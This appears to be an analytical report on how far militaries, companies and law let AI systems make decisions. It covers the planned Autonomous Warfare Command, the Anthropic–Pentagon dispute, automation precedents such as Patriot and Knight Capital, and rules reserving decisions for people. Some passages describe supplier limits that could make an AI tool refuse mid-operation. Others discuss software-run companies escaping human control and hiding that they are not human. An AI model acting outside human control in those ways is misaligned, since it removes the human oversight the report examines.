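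In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Despite its name, it would be a headquarters run by people under a four-star officer. It doesn't exist yet. A Senate committee has approved a version of it, but Congress has not passed the bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*.

On 30 November the planning team, Project Agincourt, set its deadlines in a one-page memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). By 4 December, the team was to send guidance to the forces and direct the services to set up careers in robotics. It must consult Congress about the command's powers, including over purchasing, by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is supposed to reach an initial working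 capability by 1 October 2027.

Those dates could easily slip. The start-up money depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass, according to Myers in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026). But the planners wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, so some of the work could go ahead without a new law.

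The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems while "winning the cost exchange", which broadly means making the enemy spend more than you do. The mission does not change who may authorise force. In the short run the command would create jobs for people, including a new headquarters staff and robotics specialists in each service, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory predicts. But in the longer term, if the Pentagon succeeds in buying drones far faster than it can train pilots, each pilot will have to supervise more of them, and people will have less time for each attack.

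### What is known about China

Evidence from China is scarcer, and most of it concerns research and purchasing. China's 2019 defence white paper describes war as moving towards "intelligentized" forms. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET examined 343 AI-related contracts of the Chinese armed forces, which covered intelligence analysis, autonomous vehicles, maintenance and other work. Contracts show which systems the armed forces wanted, but not whether those systems worked or whether an officer could overrule them.

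Two reports describe Chinese research on AI for military command, but neither shows that Chinese commanders use such a system in the field. In 2024 the South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" that researchers at a Chinese military college had put in charge of simulated battles. They confined it to the laboratory because Chinese rules reserve command of real forces for people. In 2025 Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed to have used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

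China's political system could either discourage or encourage handing military decisions to AI. The Communist Party insists on controlling the army, which is a reason not to let software make important decisions. But party leaders who want a loyal army might also find obedient machines attractive, especially if they trusted the software more than they trusted their generals. The published evidence isn't enough to determine which motive is stronger.

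### Whether a supplier can set limits

A supplier trains the model and writes the terms of use, which might let it stop an army from delegating too much to AI. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether it can.

The US military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a court petition that it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Talks collapsed in early 2026, and Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk under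 two laws.

According to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance. The Pentagon argued that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights. AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Each side has a point. An army can't plan around a tool that might refuse an order halfway through a war, but a supplier may know better than its customer when its product is likely to fail. A company's ban is also a poor substitute for a law, because the company can change it or lose the contract.

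The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker reported that in November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two bans in Anthropic's petition.

The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, calling the government's record "slim" in the opening of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon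 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The court's reasoning could affect every AI supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. The court still thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. Any other company that trains a model for the Pentagon could also, in theory, send updates.

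Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because, since 2018, the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work, but other federal agencies can still buy it.

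Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, including everything on Maven. He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wants several. This makes it harder for any one supplier to impose conditions, since the Pentagon can switch to a rival faster than it could in 2026.

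Limits could still hold if all the leading suppliers insisted on them. OpenAI, which helped replace Anthropic, says its contracts prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, for mass domestic surveillance or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon punished Anthropic for similar terms, so it is puzzling that it would accept these. Perhaps the exact wording leaves it more freedom, or perhaps it objected mainly to a company publicly claiming the last word. OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions and not make them alone. OpenAI would have trouble enforcing its terms if it couldn't see how the military used its models on classified networks.

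The bans on autonomous weapons cover weapons that attack without a person's approval, so they leave out most of the ways a military could route its decisions through AI. Using a model to rank 1,000 targets for officers to approve doesn't obviously break the bans, even if the officers approve nearly all of its suggestions.

### What officials haven't measured in public

Pentagon officials may well be right that people still make the targeting decisions, but their statements don't show how much time commanders spend on each one. The department's Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgement over the use of force, so officials would say much the same whether commanders spent an hour or ten seconds. Israel's official rule required an independent examination of every target, and the public heard about 20-second checks only because an officer talked to a journalist.

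Publishing how often commanders reject AI proposals would help, but the figure could mislead. Suppose a system considers 20 plans and shows a commander three. If she rejects two and picks the third, her recorded rejection rate is two-thirds, even though the software had already discarded 17 plans without her knowledge. Counting how often commanders order something that was not on the list would be more revealing.

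Officers may become worse over time at knowing when to refuse what an AI proposes, even if the army's approval rule stays the same. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement from a society of human factors specialists, cites decades of research in which automation left people with a poor grasp of the situation and declining manual skills. The society was urging Congress to restrict military AI, so it had reason to stress the dangers, but the finding is old and comes from many fields.

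When the Pentagon replaced Claude on Maven, it could have tested how much its models decide by giving the old and new models the same intelligence and comparing the targets they proposed. If the lists differed and officers approved most of the targets on each, the choice of model was determining whom the military attacked. Michael told reporters only that troops liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either.

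## Earlier cases of decisions handed to machines

Outsiders can rarely see how carefully today's officers and managers check an AI system. Older kinds of automation left better records, often because investigators examined them after an accident. The closest precedents are share trading and air defence, where people let software make decisions they had once made themselves. Sceptics of rapid automation more often cite the electrification of factories, which didn't hand any decisions to machines but is good evidence of how long organisations take to rebuild around a new technology.

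### How factories switched to electricity

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Machines drew power from the shafts through belts, so they had to stand in rows along the shafts. Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, and early adopters put a motor where the engine had been (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Later, they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work only once each machine had its own motor, a system called unit drive.

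The 1919 share in the table comes from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), by the economic historians David and Wright. The other figures are Devine's.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
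| 1929 | About 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years when electricity took over half of factory power, and then by 72% in the next ten. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) described this delay to explain why computers hadn't yet raised productivity much. David and Wright attribute the slow adoption largely to old plants that still worked. Suppose a working steam plant costs $100 a day to run, while a new electric plant costs $75 a day to run plus $40 a day to pay for its construction. The owner should keep the steam plant, because switching would raise her costs to $115 a day. If she has to build a new plant anyway, she should choose electricity.

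Owners could also easily underestimate the benefit. Devine reports that fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even a large saving on coal reduced total costs very little. But manufacturers who used unit drive often got 20% to 30% more output from the same machines, floor space and workers. Those figures come from reports at engineers' meetings around 1901, where owners with disappointing results may have been less willing to speak.

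Redesign was one of several causes of the 1920s boom. Electricity prices fell after 1914–17, and the end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise industrial wages, relative to other prices, to 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, also links the delay to electricity transmission and access to finance. It finds that firms that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to firms that didn't.

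People kept all the decisions about production. David and Wright even argue that unit drive gave workers more room for discretion, because each machine had its own power supply. A broken motor also stopped only one machine, whereas a broken shaft in the old system stopped a whole room of machines or even the whole factory.

### Whether software would face the same delay

An AI agent can redesign its own workflow without a new building. If reorganising cost the owner in the example $10 a day instead of $40, she would pay $85 in total and should switch at once, even though her old plant still worked. Agents could also spread what they learned faster than the engineers who learned to build electric factories, since a company can copy a successful workflow to every office overnight. The software company studied by He and colleagues moved much of its code review to AI within a year.

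But old software can last longer than old machinery. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an anonymous online summary of David's 1990 paper, he warned that a firm's data and processes don't wear out physically, so age alone never forces a firm to replace them. A bank, for example, can keep patching its payment system for decades. Old methods can also survive competition for a long time. One shoe factory in Maine ran its machines from electrically driven shafts until 1962.

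A forty-year delay therefore seems unlikely for work done entirely in software. It is more plausible for organisations where an agent needs a regulator's permission, access to another company's records or a rebuilt warehouse. Narayanan and Kapoor's electricity precedent is stronger for these organisations than for a new online company with no old procedures.

### Trading by algorithm

American stock exchanges began routing orders electronically in the 1970s. By 2010, high-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for roughly half or more of share trading. The handover lasted more than thirty years, and firms had a strong reason to continue it because programs traded faster and often more cheaply than people.

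People still chose what to buy or sell. On 6 May 2010, a trader at an investment firm wanted to hedge by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader could have sold them as a block, handed the job to a broker or managed the sale personally. Instead, the trader used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

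That rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders passed those contracts back and forth and doubled the volume, it would sell 18,000, even though no new buyers had appeared. The Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Some traders withdrew from the market, and with few buyers left, certain shares briefly traded at absurd prices.

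An automatic five-second pause in E-mini trading helped end the fall. In June 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, approved similar circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. The pause gave people time to look for a mistake, but they didn't have to approve trades once the market was running normally.

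Circuit breakers respond to prices and may not stop a firm from ruining itself with ordinary-looking trades, so in November 2010 the SEC also adopted a market access rule. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Their systems must be designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed a preset limit on credit or capital. Each broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

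### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, lacked those checks, and its trading system failed. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who installed new code on only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The new code reused a software switch that had once activated an old program. Knight had stopped using that program in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight had moved the function the program used to detect when an order was complete.

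On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's eighth server ran the old program. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight had people monitoring its trading. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior employees saw a huge position building up soon after trading began. However, the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them already, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software stopped trading when the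 account exceeded it. While searching for the fault, technicians removed the correct code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It objected that Knight's controls couldn't stop bad orders automatically, and that the chief executive's certification for 2012 didn't say what the rule required it to say. The SEC did not demand that people approve each order, which would have been impossible at Knight's speed of roughly 1,500 trades a second.

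Competition was only one reason automated trading continued. A firm that slowed down by itself would have lost business, but the SEC could have slowed every firm in the American market at once. It kept automated trading partly because investors also benefited from faster and cheaper trades. People set the limits and decided whether to restart trading after a halt, while software enforced the limits on individual trades.

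### Air defence at sea

Navies automated air defence because missiles left crews too little time to react, which fits the usual argument that the need for speed leads to automation. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy introduced in 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once a crew has put it in automatic mode. Aegis, which entered service in 1983, coordinates a warship's radar and longer-range missiles. It can also fire by itself, but only if the crew has switched on rules that define which targets qualify. People decide when the danger justifies automatic fire, and can hold fire or turn either system off.

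Leaving an automated defense off can also be deadly. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun, was on standby, and 37 sailors died.

A year later, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but people identified the target and decided to fire. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and came to believe the airliner was an attacking fighter. Aegis correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported it was descending towards them. The captain fired about seven minutes after the plane took off.

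The Navy's investigators recommended changes to the displays, including a clearer indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy also began research into how crews make decisions under stress. It didn't respond by letting Aegis decide on its own whether an unidentified aircraft was hostile, which would have been risky because the same data can mean different things in peace and war. But the Vincennes case is strong evidence that human approval doesn't make a decision safe, even when the machine's information is correct.

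### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, recounts its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

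The Army began using the Patriot missile system's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each engagement. Confidence in Patriot grew, and the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes control passing to the machine "by degrees". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

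In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot's software misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery that fired on it was working on its own because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the region, according to FlightGlobal. Its newly trained operators believed they were acting in self-defence, and the rules allowed them to fire.

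Commanders then put launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before the system fired. But when radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired at once. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead. The safeguard depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, what mode other crews' equipment was in.

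Two wrong shots out of eleven is an error rate of 18%, but Patriot's software may have been far more accurate than that suggests. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook one flight in 20,000 for a missile and recognised every real missile, it would fire at about two friendly aircraft and nine missiles, which gives the same 18%. If the enemy had launched 900 missiles, the share of wrong shots would have been 0.2%. Whether automatic fire is sensible or reckless can therefore depend on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky, even when the software is the same.

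After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This returned control to humans, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions remained. The change carried little risk at the time because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. If more had arrived, permission would often have come too late. The Defense Science Board, which judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, recommended giving operators more control in general.

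Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 but didn't make it much longer, and Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script. He concludes that Patriot with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He says officials had often assumed that humans were in control if somebody was sitting at the console.

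### Where machines took over first

In both trading and air defence, people gave machines the most freedom in fast, narrow tasks with measurable results. A broker can compare the price an algorithm obtained with the market price, and a ship's crew knows whether a missile hit. People still decided what to trade and whether to go to war. They could make those decisions slowly and couldn't easily measure the results.

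Measurable results didn't always lead to quick correction. Knight learned of its mistake within an hour, but Patriot went twelve years between major wars, long enough for the Army to become overconfident. People study these famous cases because they involved great speed and serious failures. Courts and insurers have also relied on simple risk scores for decisions that were neither urgent nor easy to evaluate. The pattern therefore fits machines that act on their own much better than machines that advise.

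General-purpose agents could loosen this pattern because their makers don't have to build a new system for each task. Knight's router could not have proposed an investment strategy, and Phalanx cannot plan a campaign. An agent that places orders can also be asked which supplier to drop or whom to hire, so its role may depend more on what people allow it to do than on engineering. In an experiment, Andon Labs gave Luna authority over hiring and dismissal, where good results take months to appear and are hard to attribute to one decision. Programming, where agents have advanced furthest, still fits the old pattern fairly well because a developer can test code within minutes.

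Agents may also make tasks urgent that weren't urgent before. Phalanx must react quickly because enemy missiles arrive quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, AI-written code helped create more work than human reviewers could handle, and AI reviewers took over part of it. Reviews became urgent only because there were so many proposals, and managers could have chosen to produce fewer.

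## What the law requires a human to decide

After the flash crash, American regulators let software keep trading but required the chief executive of each broker to certify its controls every year. Similarly, many laws that affect AI reserve a role for a person but don't specify how much that person must understand before signing. The table shows whether the main rules protect formal or real authority, and who could change them.

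| Rule | What it reserves for people | Authority protected | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's rule on directors | Every seat on a corporation's board | Formal, with weak protection for real | Delaware's legislature |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | A part in important decisions about individuals | Both | The EU's lawmakers |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to overrule and stop high-risk systems | Mainly real | The EU's lawmakers |
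| California's law on dismissals | A part in dismissing workers | Formal at least | California's legislature |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Both, loosely | The defence secretary or the president |
| US nuclear policy in statute | Carrying out a president's order | Mainly formal | Congress |
| US and Chinese nuclear statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Formal | Either government, at any time |

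### Directors must be human

Most of the largest American companies are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors must manage a corporation's business or direct the people who do. The board can have just one member, but every member must be a natural person, the legal term for a human being. California and Nevada also require directors to be human, according to Cal Corporate Law's *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*.

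A corporation therefore can't do without people altogether, but one with 10,000 AI agents and a single human director would comply with the law. A director who spent ten hours a year on each such company could direct 200 of them in a working year of 2,000 hours.

Delaware's statute lets a board delegate most of its work. The board itself must take some actions, such as approving a merger before shareholders vote on it, but boards normally leave daily management to officers. The statute doesn't require officers to be natural persons, but that doesn't mean a board could appoint software as chief executive. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that, under the general law of agency, only a person can act as someone's agent. The statute doesn't, however, forbid a human chief executive from letting software make the choices that she announces.

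The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, but it doesn't mention software. A director who followed a chatbot's advice might lose that protection, unless a court treated the advice as a company record. An officer could easily solve this by putting her name on the AI system's report, which could protect the directors without making them better informed.

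Directors can also sign a written consent that takes effect when a later event occurs within 60 days, and they can revoke it at any time before it takes effect. A board could conceivably consent to buying a rival if an AI system valued the rival at a certain figure or more. The directors would keep their formal authority, but the system's valuation would determine whether the purchase went ahead.

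Courts have sometimes examined whether directors really decided. In 1985, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Delaware's supreme court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent because they had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. A year later the legislature allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for that kind of carelessness. Directors must still make a good-faith effort to monitor the company, but shareholders find it hard to prove that directors haven't. A board that approved an AI system's plan in ten minutes might be breaching its duties with little personal risk to its members.

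Daeenabi, in a note in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that corporations should be free to appoint AI directors alongside human ones. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would instead bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. The bill would cover officers, for whom Delaware law leaves a gap, but a human officer could still follow an AI system's advice.

### Companies without members

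Delaware's rule on directors applies only to corporations. A limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible because its owners, called members, write most of its rules in an operating agreement. The law professor Shawn Bayern noticed that this agreement could commit the company to do whatever a piece of software decides.

*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) describes how someone might use an LLC to give software legal capacity. The founder sets up the LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the software determines what the company does. She transfers to the company the computers and other property the software needs, then withdraws. If the plan works, the company can own property, sign contracts and go to court with no person in charge of it. Bayern and colleagues imagine using this arrangement for an online storage service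 that rents space from larger providers, and for an archive whose founder doesn't trust future managers to preserve it.

The last step is the most doubtful. Many American states have adopted a uniform statute that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days unless the operating agreement sets another period, so the founder might write in a longer one. In Germany, most legal scholars think a company can exist without members only until someone winds it up. In Britain, a limited liability partnership with no members couldn't sign its accounts, and the registrar could eventually strike it off. Bayern and colleagues conclude that the safest British version would keep two human members.

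LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts the legal argument and finds it alarming. He expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies that people control, because nobody can imprison a program for running a fraud. Having a company would also give the program a legal identity that could conceal that it isn't human. LoPucki doubts that governments could stop this, because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to a place with looser rules.

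Critics object that courts would block companies that are run by software and have no owner, either because they are too unlike anything the law has known or because judges would fear the consequences. Bayern (2019) answers these objections in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, but his answer depends on judges following the wording of statutes written without software in mind. The objection to such literal readings seems fairly strong, since a judge who saw an LLC with no owner defrauding people would have good reason to look for a way to dissolve it.

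A me-too reading of a statute gives software whatever the statute gives human owners, whether or not lawmakers intended it. Software may not need such a reading to gain control, because a company with one willing human member can follow its software just as closely. Bayern and colleagues argue that an AI system could similarly gain influence in an ordinary company even if the law kept it out of every official role. They suggest asking how often managers consult the system, on which questions, and how often they cite its answers to justify a decision.

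Arbel et al. (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. Courts could hold the company liable for what its AI agents did, and the agents would have a reason to avoid liability because the company would own the computing power they needed. The proposal would legalise something close to a fully automated firm while keeping an identifiable human owner.

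So far, American states have moved mainly to deny AI systems legal personhood, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024. These laws stop a program from becoming a legal person, but they don't obviously stop an LLC, which is already a legal person, from following a program's decisions.

### Decisions about individuals

European data protection law places more weight than company law on whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as when a bank refuses a loan. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review.

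Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a bank can't avoid the rule by having a clerk click "approve", because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German agency that calculated credit scores. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if a bank drew strongly on it, even though the bank formally decided whether to lend.

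The same reasoning could apply to AI agents that hire staff, as one did in Stockholm. But it wouldn't apply to most business decisions, because Article 22 protects individuals. A company can therefore let an AI system choose its prices, products and strategy without giving anyone a right to a human decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers must build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies someone remotely by their face, two people must generally verify the match before anyone acts on it.

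Apart from such special cases, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no minimum time for a review. An employer could buy well-designed software, train its reviewers and give each of them 29 seconds per application. A regulator could argue that this isn't effective oversight, but only if it found out about the practice.

The EU has also delayed the oversight duties, whereas Article 22 already applies. For uses such as hiring, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

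California's September 2026 law against dismissals decided by AI alone leaves open how much a human must do, as does the word "solely" in the European rule. If a brief human signature is enough to make a dismissal lawful, the law protects only formal authority. It would also protect real authority if courts or regulators required a reviewer who knows the worker's record and can stop the dismissal.

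### What "appropriate" human judgement means

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't restrict European armies. The best-known military rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

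The directive does not require a human in the loop. American diplomats explained at the UN in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that such judgement isn't the same as manual control. A missile like Harpy could comply because its operators exercise their judgement before launch.

The directive requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions and give it controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Some defensive systems that people supervise are exempt from this review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need.

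These requirements give officers some real authority, because an officer who knows how a weapon behaves can decide sensibly when to use it. But the directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets can fall outside it. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so the offensive agent that Army Cyber Command wants would not need a review under the directive.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the defence secretary in June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It isn't clear whether the secretary has issued the new version. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

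Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution after the administration had placed fairly few limits on AI companies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption. The memorandum's text better supports the second reading. It requires military AI to be "controllable", but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A weapon that attacks by itself while someone watches could meet that definition.

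The Pentagon's developers appear to follow softer rules only loosely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six principles of responsible AI from a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Most teams had at least begun to apply the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

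### Nuclear weapons

In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle keeps officers in the process who might refuse an unlawful order or notice a mistake. As a statement of policy, however, the provision is weaker than a ban with penalties.

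In 2024 the Biden administration set a broader rule for its own agencies, which forbade them to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. The word "informing" mattered because a president with a few minutes to respond depends almost entirely on what others report. If a rule covered only the order itself, he would keep his formal authority, but software could still determine what he believes is happening.

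That rule was guidance under a national security memorandum. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded both the earlier memorandum and its "associated guidance". The new memorandum also called for a classified annex, so a similar rule may exist in secret, and nuclear forces have their own procedures. Still, the president could remove the public rule without Congress, while changing the statute requires an act of Congress.

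Presidents Biden and Xi also affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections. It doesn't mention the warning systems that would inform the decision, so at most it protects people's formal authority to decide. It may still have been useful, because neither government has an obvious reason to want software to launch its missiles, and each benefits from knowing that the other agrees.

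### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, a five-day conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to spend two more years developing rules for autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend whether the rules should be legally binding. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

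Most governments want binding rules. In October, 163 states supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Even if each party independently had only a 1% chance of objecting to a treaty, there would be a 72% chance that at least one objected. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 landmine ban did, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban.

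For now, the existing laws of war apply. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties limit how an army may use an autonomous weapon, but don't require a person to approve each attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

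Even a strong treaty could leave much of the problem unaddressed, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Israeli officers have described a process in which an officer spends 20 seconds approving each name on a list that software produced. A treaty might not cover that process, since a person intervenes before the attack.

### Which rules competition wears down

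The SCHUFA case is good evidence that law can keep people in charge of decisions. Banks had a commercial reason to rely on credit scores, but the court still treated heavy reliance on them as automated decision-making. The rule applies to every bank that lends in the EU, so a bank that reviews applications carefully doesn't have to compete there with banks that are exempt.

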